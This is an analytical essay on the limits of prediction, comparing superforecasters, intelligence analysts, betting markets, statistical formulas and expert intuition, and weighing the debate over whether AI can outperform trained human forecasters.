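|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals: untrained, then trained | 0.21, 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Teams: untrained, then trained | 0.18, 0.16 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Untrained: individuals, then teams | 0.22, 0.18 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Trained: individuals, then teams | 0.19, 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Trained teams, then superforecasters | 0.14, 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
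| Untrained individuals, then superforecasters | 0.19, 0.08 | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

Noise reduction contributes the most in every row. It accounts for nearly all the benefit of a course meant to remove bias. It also accounts for about half of the superforecasters' lead over untrained individuals, while better information accounts for only about a sixth. Satopää and colleagues conclude that discipline may matter more than creativity.

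A forecaster who makes smaller random errors will discriminate better without learning anything new, because such errors raise the probabilities given to some events that won't happen and lower those given to some that will. So although Mellers and colleagues had found that superforecasters owed much of their accuracy to better discrimination, this doesn't necessarily mean they had more insight.

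"Noise" also has a broader meaning here than in a noise audit. The BIN model counts overconfidence as noise because exaggerated forecasts vary more than they should. Someone who exaggerates in the same way every time would count as noisy, though others might call that a bias.

The percentages also need some caution. With the estimated values, the model implies Brier scores of about 0.25 for untrained individuals and 0.13 for superforecasters, but the actual scores were 0.19 and 0.08. It gets the difference between the groups about right but overstates both groups' error. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that the noise term could absorb patterns their model misses, although the method recovered the right values from simulated data. The finding that noise matters most seems fairly secure because it holds across all six comparisons, but the exact shares are less certain.

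### A better lower bound

Trained teams scored 0.14 and superforecasters scored 0.08 on the same 140 questions, so the trained teams could have lowered their score by 0.06 using news that was largely public. This is a lower bound on the possible improvement, as it was with the formulas that beat experts.

Even 0.08 was apparently not the best attainable score. By the model's estimates, superforecasters' forecasts still contained some noise and a little bias. Under its equations, removing both would cut the expected Brier score by roughly a fifth, even if the forecasters learned nothing more about the world.

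They also seem to have given up some accuracy to win. In the last ten days or so of a question, superforecasters' forecasts of change were too low on average, and more biased than those of ordinary teams. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the leader board tempted them to exaggerate. A forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by reporting what she believes, but exaggerating can improve her chance of coming first. If she believes an event has a 5 percent chance and says 0.5 percent, she will score slightly better 95 percent of the time and may climb the rankings, but her expected score gets worse by (0.05 − 0.005)², or about 0.002.

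Some of the remaining error was surely unavoidable. In the first year, forecasters estimated the chance that a clash involving government forces would kill someone in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20 percent, the historical rate for a four-month period, and sensibly lowered their estimate as weeks passed without an incident. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams scored 0.72 on that question, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone. Mellers and colleagues say nobody knows how close their forecasters came to the best possible accuracy.

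### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30 percent?

The project's volunteers were educated amateurs, so their scores alone don't show how superforecasters compare with professional experts. Many people cite a claim that superforecasters did about 30 percent better than US intelligence analysts with access to classified information. The claim comes from a November 2013 *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius, who got it from a participant in the project.

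The main published evidence is a study by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and others. The study compared forecasts from analysts' internal prediction market, which ran on classified networks, with the Good Judgment Project's forecasts on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. The project's best method was 34.7 percent more accurate than the analysts' market.

Leech and Yagudin (2022) argue in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review by the consultancy Arb Research, that this result doesn't support the popular claim. The comparison varied both who was forecasting and how their forecasts were combined. The volunteers' forecasts were pooled with weighting and sharpening, while the analysts' came from a thinly traded play-money market. When Goldstein compared the analysts' market with a market of the project's volunteers, the two did about equally well. The simple average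 of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. Leech and Yagudin infer that much of the 34.7 percent could come from the pooling method. Goldstein had also picked that method after seeing the results, although several of the project's other methods came within 2 percent of it.

The winning pool combined thousands of ordinary volunteers with a few dozen superforecasters. Leech and Yagudin's post had mistakenly said that it consisted of superforecasters, and they corrected it after a reader objected. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler confirm the pool's makeup and say that no data directly compare superforecasters with the analysts' market. They add that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius published his figure, so he may have seen results from an earlier year. The closest evidence they have is indirect and comes from the following year, when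 a market made up only of superforecasters was about as accurate as the pooling method that had beaten the analysts.

It is also unclear how well the analysts' market represents intelligence analysts. Its participants were volunteers, and *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is* (2019) suggests that it may have attracted the best forecasters among the analysts, which would make the project's win more impressive. But a specialist on the Horn of Africa could bet on the price of the rouble, so many of the forecasts may not have been expert ones.

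The evidence still supports the narrower finding that unpaid or barely paid amateurs using public sources, with a good algorithm to combine their answers, produced better forecasts than a system in which professionals had access to secrets. This is stronger evidence about the intelligence agencies' method of combining forecasts than about the ability of any individual analyst.

Leech and Yagudin searched for other comparisons between skilled forecasters and experts and found surprisingly few. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals were about equally accurate. In the only study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, which was unpublished, the forecasters had an advantage of about 3 percent. Leech and Yagudin are 99 percent confident that top forecasters beat the public and 95 percent confident that top forecasters beat simple models, but they don't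 think the evidence shows that top forecasters beat experts. They put a 33 percent chance on an expert being able to match the best forecasters after taking a basic course and forecasting regularly.

### Accuracy further ahead

Most of the tournament's questions closed within months. Kokotajlo quotes a finding that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead, which shows that their skill extends beyond the final weeks. But their relative advantage shrinks the further ahead they forecast. In the second-year scores, superforecasters had 73 percent less error than untrained individuals in a question's last week and 46 percent less in its first week.

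There is much less evidence on forecasts that look more than a year or so ahead. Kokotajlo reads the evidence as showing that geopolitical events are somewhat predictable up to about two years ahead, and much harder to predict five, ten or twenty years ahead.

A more recent tournament tests accuracy about three years ahead. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that Tetlock helped to found, recruited 169 superforecasters and domain experts to forecast risks to humanity, along with shorter-term developments in areas such as energy, weapons and AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the first 38 of the 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

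Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants, including superforecasters, did not beat two rules of the kind Tetlock had compared his experts with: predict no change, or extend the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median forecast probably beat the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

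Part of the reason is that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and a rule that expects little change does well on those. IARPA had chosen questions whose sensible answers lay between 10 and 90 percent, which left more room for judgment. The later results show that the superforecasters' clear lead in one tournament doesn't automatically carry over to different questions, a longer horizon and opponents who know the subject. Because the questions differed in this way, the results don't prove that skill disappears after three years.

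### The AI results that forecasters missed

The superforecasters' worst misses were about AI. Participants forecast how well AI systems would do on three standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). They also forecast when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

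| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One miss at 9 percent would mean little. The superforecasters' probabilities would give all four results together a chance of about 3 in 100,000 if the results were independent, but general progress in language models drove all of them. The misses therefore look more like one serious misjudgment of the pace of AI than four separate errors. Habits that work well in geopolitics, such as starting from past rates and expecting the status quo to last, probably made the forecasts too low when progress sped up.

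The domain experts did better on AI, but this may reflect a general tendency to expect fast progress rather than an understanding of the technology. They were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about climate technology, where that optimism was wrong. The experts' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, while the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts expected 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters 0.32 million, while the actual figure was 0.01 million. A tendency to expect fast progress would have helped the experts on AI and hurt them on climate, which fits their near tie with the superforecasters overall.

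Accuracy on these questions also does not show whose longer-term forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of the risk that AI, or any other threat, poses to humanity by 2100. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and the domain experts gave it 9 percent.

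## The argument that human judgment is already close to the limit of prediction

A month before the outcomes, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.08, but the tournament data don't show how much of that error was avoidable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think well-trained teams have very little room to improve. They made this claim in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, where they argue that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and not as an impending superintelligence.

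### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

Human biology has barely changed since prehistory, but better knowledge and tools have enormously increased what people can do. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore conclude that AI should be compared with people who have technology to help them. They consider slowness the most serious human weakness, and it is why machines dominate chess. But they argue that few real-world tasks reward fast calculation as chess does. Where one does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part, and people stay in charge of the rest.

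They therefore expect AI to far outperform people in relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. In many others, they believe irreducible error is high and human performance is "essentially near that limit". Their two examples are forecasting geopolitical events such as elections and persuading people to act against their own self-interest. In forecasting, they predict AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools.

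Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about forecasting is compatible with most of the evidence against expert judgment. They can accept that unaided professionals are often inaccurate and noisy, and still doubt that a much more capable mind could add a lot to the best combination of people and tools. That combination can include a simple formula that beats a clinician, since the clinician's hospital could use it, or a team that averages its members' answers.

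In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that they think irreducible error can change over time. Better polling makes election forecasts more accurate, training helps forecasters use the extra data, and AI may help researchers improve the training. They expect such advances to help both people and machines. They hypothesize that huge amounts of computation don't give machines a decisive advantage in forecasting, as they do in chess. They think the computation behind a forecast is fairly simple, so an expert team with modest tools can achieve almost all the accuracy that the data allow.

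This explanation treats data and training alike, but they affect the limit differently. New data can lower the irreducible error. If training makes forecasters more accurate on the same data, the error it removed was avoidable. The Good Judgment Project's 45-minute course made people more accurate, so the untrained volunteers were not at the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor need the narrower claim that today's best-trained teams have already made nearly all the gains available from training.

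They offer little direct evidence that forecasting needs only simple computation, and the link between frequent updating and accuracy in the tournament suggests that speed matters. A machine can read and update much faster than a person. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes paying $8 for a forecast with 212 sources that an AI system produced in five minutes. A human team could do the same reading, but would seldom do it for one question. It is unclear how much the extra reading improves accuracy, because the hundredth article about an election mostly repeats earlier ones.

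It is also unclear what result would disprove the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they don't know how much to allow for minor human limitations such as poor calibration, and the size of that allowance could determine whether the prediction holds. Satopää and colleagues estimate that removing superforecasters' remaining noise and bias would cut their expected Brier score by about a fifth. An AI that achieved this would be a clearly better forecaster, but a defender of the prediction could attribute its whole lead to a minor human limitation.

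Which tools count as simple also matters. If the human team can consult the AI it is competing against, the AI can win only when the team changes the AI's answers for the worse. A fair test would give both sides the same information and limit the team to tools such as averaging and tables of past frequencies.

### Betting markets against a three-parameter model

The best evidence that human judgment is close to the limit of prediction comes from studies in which very different methods are almost equally accurate. If a crude rule and a sophisticated market with a lot of money at stake make nearly the same errors, perhaps those errors are unavoidable.

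In *Prediction Without Markets*, Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010) tested this with American football, baseball and films, which they chose because the events are frequent and have well-established betting markets. Nevada gamblers bet more than $1.1 billion on football in 2008, so anyone who could predict games better had a strong incentive to do so.

The football study covered more than 7,000 professional games. The simplest model used only the fact that home teams win 58 percent of the time. A second model added each team's record over its last 16 games:

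probability of a home win = 0.58 + (home team's win rate − visitors' win rate)/2

If the home team had won 12 of its last 16 games and the visitors 4, the model would give the home team an 83 percent chance. It ignores injuries, weather, tactics and everything else in the sports news. Goel and colleagues compared these models with two betting markets and with the average forecast of entrants in Probability Sports, an online contest. The table gives each method's typical error in predicting the final points difference, measured as the root mean squared error. The last column, calculated from these errors, is the share of the variation in results that each method accounts for.

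| Method | Typical error, in points | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Home advantage only | 14.5 | 0% |
| Home advantage and recent records | 13.7 | 11% |
| Average of contest entrants | 13.4 | 15% |
| Betting markets | 13.3 | 16% |

The markets' typical error was only 3 percent lower than that of the model with recent records. The gap was even smaller in baseball, where the market and the equivalent model both had a typical error of 0.49, to two decimal places, on the probability of a home win over 19,633 games. Always predicting 50 percent would give an error of 0.50.

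Goel and colleagues also looked for avoidable mistakes in the football market's predictions. They built a model that started from the market's prediction and corrected for any tendency to overrate or underrate particular teams. On games they hadn't used to fit the model, the corrected prediction was no more accurate than the market's own. That rules out this kind of mistake, but not mistakes that vary from game to game, which a cleverer forecaster might avoid.

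Alexander disputes the interpretation in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (August 2026). Predictions from recent records improved on those from home advantage by 0.8 points, and the markets improved on recent records by another 0.4. By this measure, the additional information in the markets was worth half as much as knowing which teams were playing and how good they were. Similarly, in the last column of the table, the markets accounted for about one and a half times as much variation as the model did. The 3 percent looks small mainly because every method left most of the variation in football scores unexplained.

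Alexander's main objection is that leagues design sport to be hard to predict. Salary caps and drafts spread talent evenly between teams, because few people would watch a contest whose winner was obvious. Goel and colleagues had anticipated this and repeated the analysis on games between a winning team and a losing one (37 percent of the total). The typical error was 13.5 points for the model using recent records and 13.2 for the Las Vegas market, so the market's advantage was still small.

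Alexander isn't convinced, and the test is weaker than it sounds. A team counted as winning if it had won 9 of its last 16 games, and as losing if it had lost 9. If two such teams met at the losing team's ground, the model would give the losing team a 52 percent chance of winning, so many of these supposedly lopsided games were close contests.

The film results avoid this problem, because nobody designs films to earn equal amounts. Goel and colleagues predicted the opening-weekend revenue of 97 films using only the number of screens showing each film and the number of web searches for it in the previous week. They compared this model with the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a popular play-money market. Because revenues ranged from hundreds of thousands of dollars to hundreds of millions, they measured errors on a logarithmic scale. The model's predictions were typically too high or too low by a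 factor of about 2.0 (a log error of 0.69), and the market's by a factor of about 1.9 (a log error of 0.65). The model accounted for 87 percent of the variation between films and the market for 88 percent.

This result supports the idea of diminishing returns in a domain that is quite predictable. But the formula already included some of the industry's expert judgment, because distributors and cinemas book more screens for films they expect to do well.

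Geopolitics may be more predictable than sport. Alexander points out that football markets improved on a constant forecast of 50 percent by only about 0.04 in Brier score, whereas professional forecasters on the website Metaculus, which asks mostly geopolitical questions, improved on it by 0.13. His example is whether the United States will bomb Canada next month, which anyone can answer with near certainty. The comparison shows that a limit measured in football doesn't apply to world affairs. It is much weaker evidence that anyone could do better than the professionals, because the 0.13 is accuracy that people have already achieved. Part of that improvement may also take little skill, since in the intelligence community's tournament, giving every question the 19 percent rate at which the status quo changed would have improved on a constant 50 percent by about 0.10.

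Goel and colleagues also cite some evidence from politics. Polls record how people would vote today, so they overstate the leader's chances, especially long before an election. Erikson and Wlezien corrected for this and found that the corrected polls predicted election winners better than the Iowa Electronic Markets, a betting exchange. This suggests that a simple statistical method can match a market in fields other than sport. It also shows that the market was not at the limit of prediction, since a method using public information beat it.

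Whether a 3 percent advantage matters depends on its use. Goel (2010), in a blog post about the study, complains of "Gold Medal Syndrome", the habit of caring who comes first but not by how much. He notes that Usain Bolt won the 2008 Olympic 100 metres final in 9.69 seconds, and the last man, in eighth place, finished only 0.34 seconds later. That gap is 3.5 percent of Bolt's time, about the same as the market's lead over the football model. A company planning a new product could reasonably ignore a gap of that size, but a trader or an army competing with a rival might not be able to.

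### Predicting how children's lives turn out

Sport and films are narrow subjects, and perhaps the simple models did well because nobody had tried to beat them with enough data. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports a much larger attempt, the Fragile Families Challenge. It used the long-running American study of children whose families Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed. Competing teams received almost 13,000 variables about 4,242 families, covering the years from a child's birth to age nine.

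The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15. Two concerned the child (school grades and a measure of perseverance), two the household (material hardship and eviction), and two the main caregiver (losing a job and taking part in job training). Each team saw the outcomes for half the families and could use any method it liked, including machine learning. The organisers then scored the predictions on families whose outcomes no team had seen:

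score = 1 − (squared error of the predictions)/(squared error of always predicting the average)

Predictions score 1 if they are perfect and 0 if they are no more accurate than guessing the average every time. The best scores among 160 teams were about 0.2 for material hardship and school grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error is 11 percent smaller than it would be from guessing the average, and a score of 0.05 means it is less than 3 percent smaller.

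The organisers' benchmark was a regression with four variables. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, and the fourth was the same outcome, or something close to it, at age nine. The best entries could use thousands of variables but were only somewhat more accurate. Even the two most different sets of predictions from the teams were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth.

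The Challenge is strong evidence that sophisticated methods could predict little from this survey, but much weaker evidence that people are near the limit of prediction, because no human judges took part. A social worker who read the same files might have matched the benchmark or fallen far short of it.

The low scores also don't prove that the survey contained so little information. The teams had about 2,100 families to learn from and six times as many variables, so they would have struggled to tell any complicated pattern from coincidence. With a million families, the same methods might have found more. In their follow-up, Lundberg and colleagues call this part of the shortfall "learning error" and separate it from "irreducible error".

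Interviews with 40 of the families also showed that irreducible error has several sources. Some influences on a teenager's grades came after age nine, when the survey data ended. Others existed earlier but were left out of the survey or measured badly. None of these is random in the way a coin toss is. A teacher who visited Charles, the boy who had moved his schooling to the basement, might have predicted his low grades.

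The limit the Challenge found is therefore specific to one dataset and to predictions six years ahead. Better data would also help a trained team predict a family's future, so a more capable AI would gain an advantage only if it could collect or use the data in ways the team couldn't.

### Predicting who will reoffend

In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) tested human judges as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. The tool can use 137 facts about a person. Dressel and Farid wrote short descriptions of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, giving each defendant's sex, age, current charge and criminal record. They recruited 400 people online, without requiring any expertise, and asked each participant to predict whether each of 50 defendants would be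 arrested again within two years. Participants learned after each answer whether they were right, and those who scored above 65 percent earned a bonus.

| Predictor | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Average participant | 62% |
| COMPAS | 65% |
| Majority vote of 20 participants | 67% |
| Formula with age and number of previous convictions | 67% |

About 45 percent of the county's defendants were arrested again, so always predicting "no" would have been right about 55 percent of the time. Every method in the table did modestly better than that, and the two best were a vote among amateurs and a formula that used two facts. Dressel and Farid tested the formula on a larger group from the same county. They also tried a more flexible statistical method on seven facts, and it did no better. The results look like those for football, where several very different methods reached almost the same accuracy.

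The participants had an unusually easy version of the task, though. Somebody had already picked out a few relevant facts for them, and people weigh facts better when there are only a few. They also got immediate feedback, which judges seldom get.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), including Sharad Goel, who led the football study, changed these conditions in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. They got nearly the same result when they repeated the original experiment. But the algorithms beat people on the three other datasets they tried, and the gap was especially wide when participants had no feedback. The algorithms also did better than people when both had a richer set of risk factors. In some tests, the algorithms were right almost 90 percent of the time and people only about 60 percent.

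Gaps that large can mislead when the outcome is rare. Only about one in nine of the Florida defendants was arrested for a violent crime, so someone who predicted "no" every time would be right almost 90 percent of the time without distinguishing between defendants. Feedback probably helped people largely by teaching them how common reoffending was. This may also explain why Karelaia and Hogarth found no benefit from telling people the outcomes of their judgments, since they measured accuracy by correlation, which ignores a constant error.

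So untrained people given realistic files are not close to the limit, even if they looked close to it in the easier experiment. This is only weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because the algorithms that beat these people were simple statistical tools that a court could use. A complex system that predicted much better than the two-fact formula from the same information would be stronger evidence, but Dressel and Farid tried a more flexible method and it did not predict much better.

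### Earlier limits that turned out to be wrong

Alexander replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He accepts that some error is irreducible, but sees no reason to think the limit is at the human level. People differ greatly in skill, and the best person in a village will probably lose to the best in a city of a million. He argues that someone with more talent or better methods has later surpassed every supposed peak of human performance.

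Alexander applies this to the history of forecasting. An observer would have put the limit of prediction at the accuracy of professional pundits in 1980, of individual superforecasters in 2010, and of teams of superforecasters without special tools in 2020. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing in 2025, put it at the accuracy of teams with simple tools. Alexander compares this with learning that the fastest human can run 25 miles an hour and concluding that nothing in the universe can go faster.

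The history shows that the earlier limits were wrong, but it can't show that the present one is. Suppose that the lowest attainable score in some field is 0.10, and that each generation of forecasters removes half of the avoidable error:

0.20 → 0.15 → 0.125 → 0.1125 → …

Anyone who declared one of these scores to be the limit would soon be wrong. By the fourth score, though, only 0.0125 of avoidable error would remain, so it would be nearly right to say that forecasters were essentially at the limit. We should expect a long run of broken records both when the limit is far away and when people are getting close to it.

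The size of recent gains would be more informative than their number about how close human judgment is to the limit. In the intelligence community's tournament, superforecasters beat trained teams on Brier score by slightly more than trained teams beat untrained individuals, which gives no sign of a slowdown. But all three groups were forecasting during the same few years, so the scores don't show how accuracy changed over time or how much the next improvement would add.

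Alexander's imagined observers also know less than well-informed people did at the time. Meehl had published his evidence against expert judgment in 1954, so a well-informed observer in 1980 would have known that formulas often beat professionals, and would have had good reason not to treat pundits' accuracy as the limit of prediction.

The reply is more effective as a demand for a reason to think that human forecasting has almost finished improving. Training, teamwork and better ways of pooling forecasts all improved accuracy, mostly without giving anyone new facts, and teams with good methods kept finding errors that earlier teams had left in. Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for thinking that little improvement remains is that the computation is simple. If they are wrong about that, their prediction loses most of its support.

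Another part of Alexander's reply doesn't address Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis. He argues that evolution on the African savanna didn't select people for good Brier scores, so human brains are unlikely to be the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they had explicitly rejected a biological idea of human ability. They also say that he treats the fact that human performance improves over time as an objection, when this fact is central to their thesis.

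The two sides are closer on forecasting than the argument suggests. In the same reply, Alexander concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well and that the room for improvement "may not be very much". A year later he put the chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters at about 70 percent, which leaves 30 percent for a plateau at or slightly above them. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, he gives the example of weather, which nobody can forecast six months ahead, although six-day forecasts are much better than they were in 1990. He is sure that a barrier exists but unsure whether it is close to the current best or very far beyond it.

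### A low ceiling for forecasting but not for other skills

Daniel Reeves, one of the researchers behind the football study, thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about forecasting and wrong about AI. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (July 2026), he says that most predictions are about as hard as predicting next month's weather. A game between two top teams is roughly a coin toss. Knowing who is at home helps a little and studying the players helps a tiny bit more, but nothing else helps. Over the next couple of years, he expects AI to become only slightly better than the best human forecasters, but he allows that a true superintelligence might be different.

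Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as an exception, a rare task in which machines can far outperform people, whereas Reeves thinks forecasting is the exception. He expects AI eventually to become "wildly superhuman" at most things, and sees chess, mathematics and programming as early signs. He judged that by July 2026 new models were already surpassing the best humans at much of mathematics and coding. He does not think a plateau in forecasting would show that AI is weak, and compares it to a failure to beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game in which the cards decide everything.

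Alexander gives the same result more weight. He calls the forecasting prediction a "great test case" and says that if AI reaches the level of top humans and then stops improving, Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research, but that if it keeps improving, we should expect the same in other skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that AI has so far roughly reached the level of the best human forecasters. Both accounts predict that AI will reach this level, but they differ on whether it will then keep improving.

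Reeves has the stronger argument. If AI stopped improving at the level of the best human forecasters, the obvious explanation would be that elections and wars have little predictable variation left. That wouldn't show whether mathematicians or engineers are near a limit. AI forecasters could also plateau because of how developers build them, if they learn mainly from what people have written. In that case, the plateau wouldn't even show that there is a low limit on forecasting accuracy.

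A clear win for AI would be more informative. Narayanan and Kapoor chose forecasting as a task on which they expected people to perform about as well as AI, and their critics agreed that it was a good choice. If AI decisively beat trained teams at forecasting, Narayanan and Kapoor's broader claim that human performance is near the limit in many real-world tasks would be much harder to believe.

The Candy Land comparison goes too far. Candy Land involves no skill, but superforecasters had less than half the error of untrained individuals on the same questions. Reeves's study also dealt with sport and films, which is not enough to support his claim about "most things we care about predicting". Alexander suggests that some important questions, unlike the result of a football game, may depend almost entirely on facts that a sufficiently good thinker could work out now. Whether AI will take most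 human jobs by 2050 might depend in this way on facts about technology and economics. If so, the ceiling on accuracy would be high and people would be far below it. No one can check this soon, because such questions take decades to resolve, and nearly all the evidence for a low ceiling comes from events that are over within months.

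## The argument that experts know things the formulas leave out

A formula can use only the facts its designers chose, while an expert who meets the person may notice something else that matters. Meehl, who assembled the early case for formulas, also gave the best-known example of this weakness. In his example, a formula gives a 90 percent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the prediction. Broken legs are so rare that the formula's designers probably had none in their data, but a person can see at once that the injury outweighs all the other facts.

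Meehl didn't think the example rescued clinical judgment, because clinicians who are free to make exceptions tend to make too many. Simple arithmetic explains why this is costly. When an expert overrides a yes-or-no prediction, the new answer is right only if the formula was wrong. If the expert overrides a share s of all cases, and the formula was wrong in a share w of those, then

change in accuracy = s × (2w − 1)

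Suppose a formula is right 80 percent of the time and an expert overrides it in a tenth of cases. If she picks those cases at random, the formula will be wrong in about 20 percent of them, and accuracy will fall by 6 points. If the formula is wrong in 60 percent of the cases she picks, accuracy will rise by 2 points. She improves on the formula only if it is wrong in more than half the cases she picks, although it is wrong in only a fifth of cases overall. A broken leg easily meets that standard, but a feeling about a defendant's manner may not.

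### Firefighters, nurses and the conditions for trusting intuition

Gary Klein has spent much of his career studying experts whose intuitions seem to work. In the 1980s he and two colleagues studied how fire crew commanders decide what to do under time pressure. Commanders usually thought of only one option, though the researchers had expected them to compare two. A commander would recognise the kind of fire, imagine carrying out the first plan that came to mind, and change or drop it only if he foresaw a problem. Commanders could do this because they had learned many patterns over more than ten years, which helped them judge how flames would spread or whether a house was about to collapse.

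Crandall and Getchell-Reiter studied nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. The researchers questioned them about particular cases and drew up a list of signs, some of which had not appeared in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A formula built from the published literature would have left out some of the best cues.

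Interviews about remembered cases are good evidence that such cues exist, but weaker evidence of how accurate the nurses were, because a nurse may remember the baby she saved better than her false alarms. Researchers in Klein's tradition also tend to identify experts by their colleagues' opinions and to treat the best practitioners as the standard, but even the best fire commander in a city could fall well short of attainable accuracy.

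In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein set aside most of their old disagreement and describe skilled intuition as a form of recognition, like noticing that a friend looks tired. They think it deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough to provide valid cues and the person has had a good chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Feeling confident is not enough, because people can feel just as sure when they have no skill.

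By these standards, a fire commander's sense that a building is unsafe deserves more trust than a trader's hunch about a share price. People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

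One person can meet the conditions for expert judgment in some tasks but not in others. Auditors who are good with accounts receivable may be poor at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein think such uneven skill is normal, and that it makes professionals overconfident when they move from a task they have mastered to one they haven't.

Kahneman and Klein also draw a conclusion more favorable to experts from the studies in which formulas won. Most of those tasks had weak cues, which favors formulas because statistics can detect such cues and a rule applies them consistently. They know of no study in that research that clearly shows clinicians missing a highly valid cue that a formula used. Formulas also do better in very predictable settings, such as airport trains, where people fail mainly because their attention lapses. Designing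 a formula requires a measurable outcome, many similar cases and stable conditions. Researchers could therefore compare experts with formulas only on tasks that suit formulas, which excludes decisions made in a burning building.

This is a fair defence, but it can become circular if an expert's failure counts as proof that the task was impossible, because a whole profession can fail at a task that is partly predictable. Tetlock's experts forecast long-term political events no better than newspaper readers did, and Kahneman and Klein inferred that nobody could do it. The tournament that began two years after their paper showed that a few people had considerable skill at political forecasting, at least over several months.

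### Why missing outcomes can flatter a formula

Bail judges get poor feedback. A judge may hear that someone she released has committed a crime, but she never learns what the people she jailed would have done. Any researcher who tries to compare her with a formula lacks the same information. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions it is meant to improve. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem.

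Suppose 200 defendants look identical on paper, but the judge notices which of them have family in the courtroom. Nobody records this, and it turns out to matter.

| What the judge sees | Defendants | Decision | Would offend if released | Offences on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family in court | 100 | release | 10 | 10 |
| Nobody in court | 100 | jail | 50 | none |

A researcher who fits a formula to the released defendants will find that 10 percent of them offended. Because all 200 look the same on paper, the formula gives everyone a risk of 10 percent. The judge then seems to have jailed 100 people who were no more dangerous than those she released, and the researcher concludes that releasing them would add only 10 offences, when it would add 50. This comparison is too favourable to the formula because the researcher fitted it only to people the judge had already picked out as safe.

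If the formula would jail someone whom the judge released, the researcher knows whether that person offended. The outcome is missing only when the formula would release someone whom the judge jailed. Even then, the comparison misleads only if the judge's private knowledge helps her predict who will offend. If she had jailed 100 of the defendants by tossing a coin, they would have been as risky as those she released, and the estimate of added offences would have been about right.

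### Bail decisions in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) avoids the problem of missing outcomes by comparing lenient and strict judges. New York City assigns cases to judges almost at random, so both kinds of judge see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The outcomes for everyone released are known. An algorithm picks the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, which leaves 80 to compare with the strict judge's 80. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 offend, the algorithm has chosen the additional people to jail better than the strict judge did.

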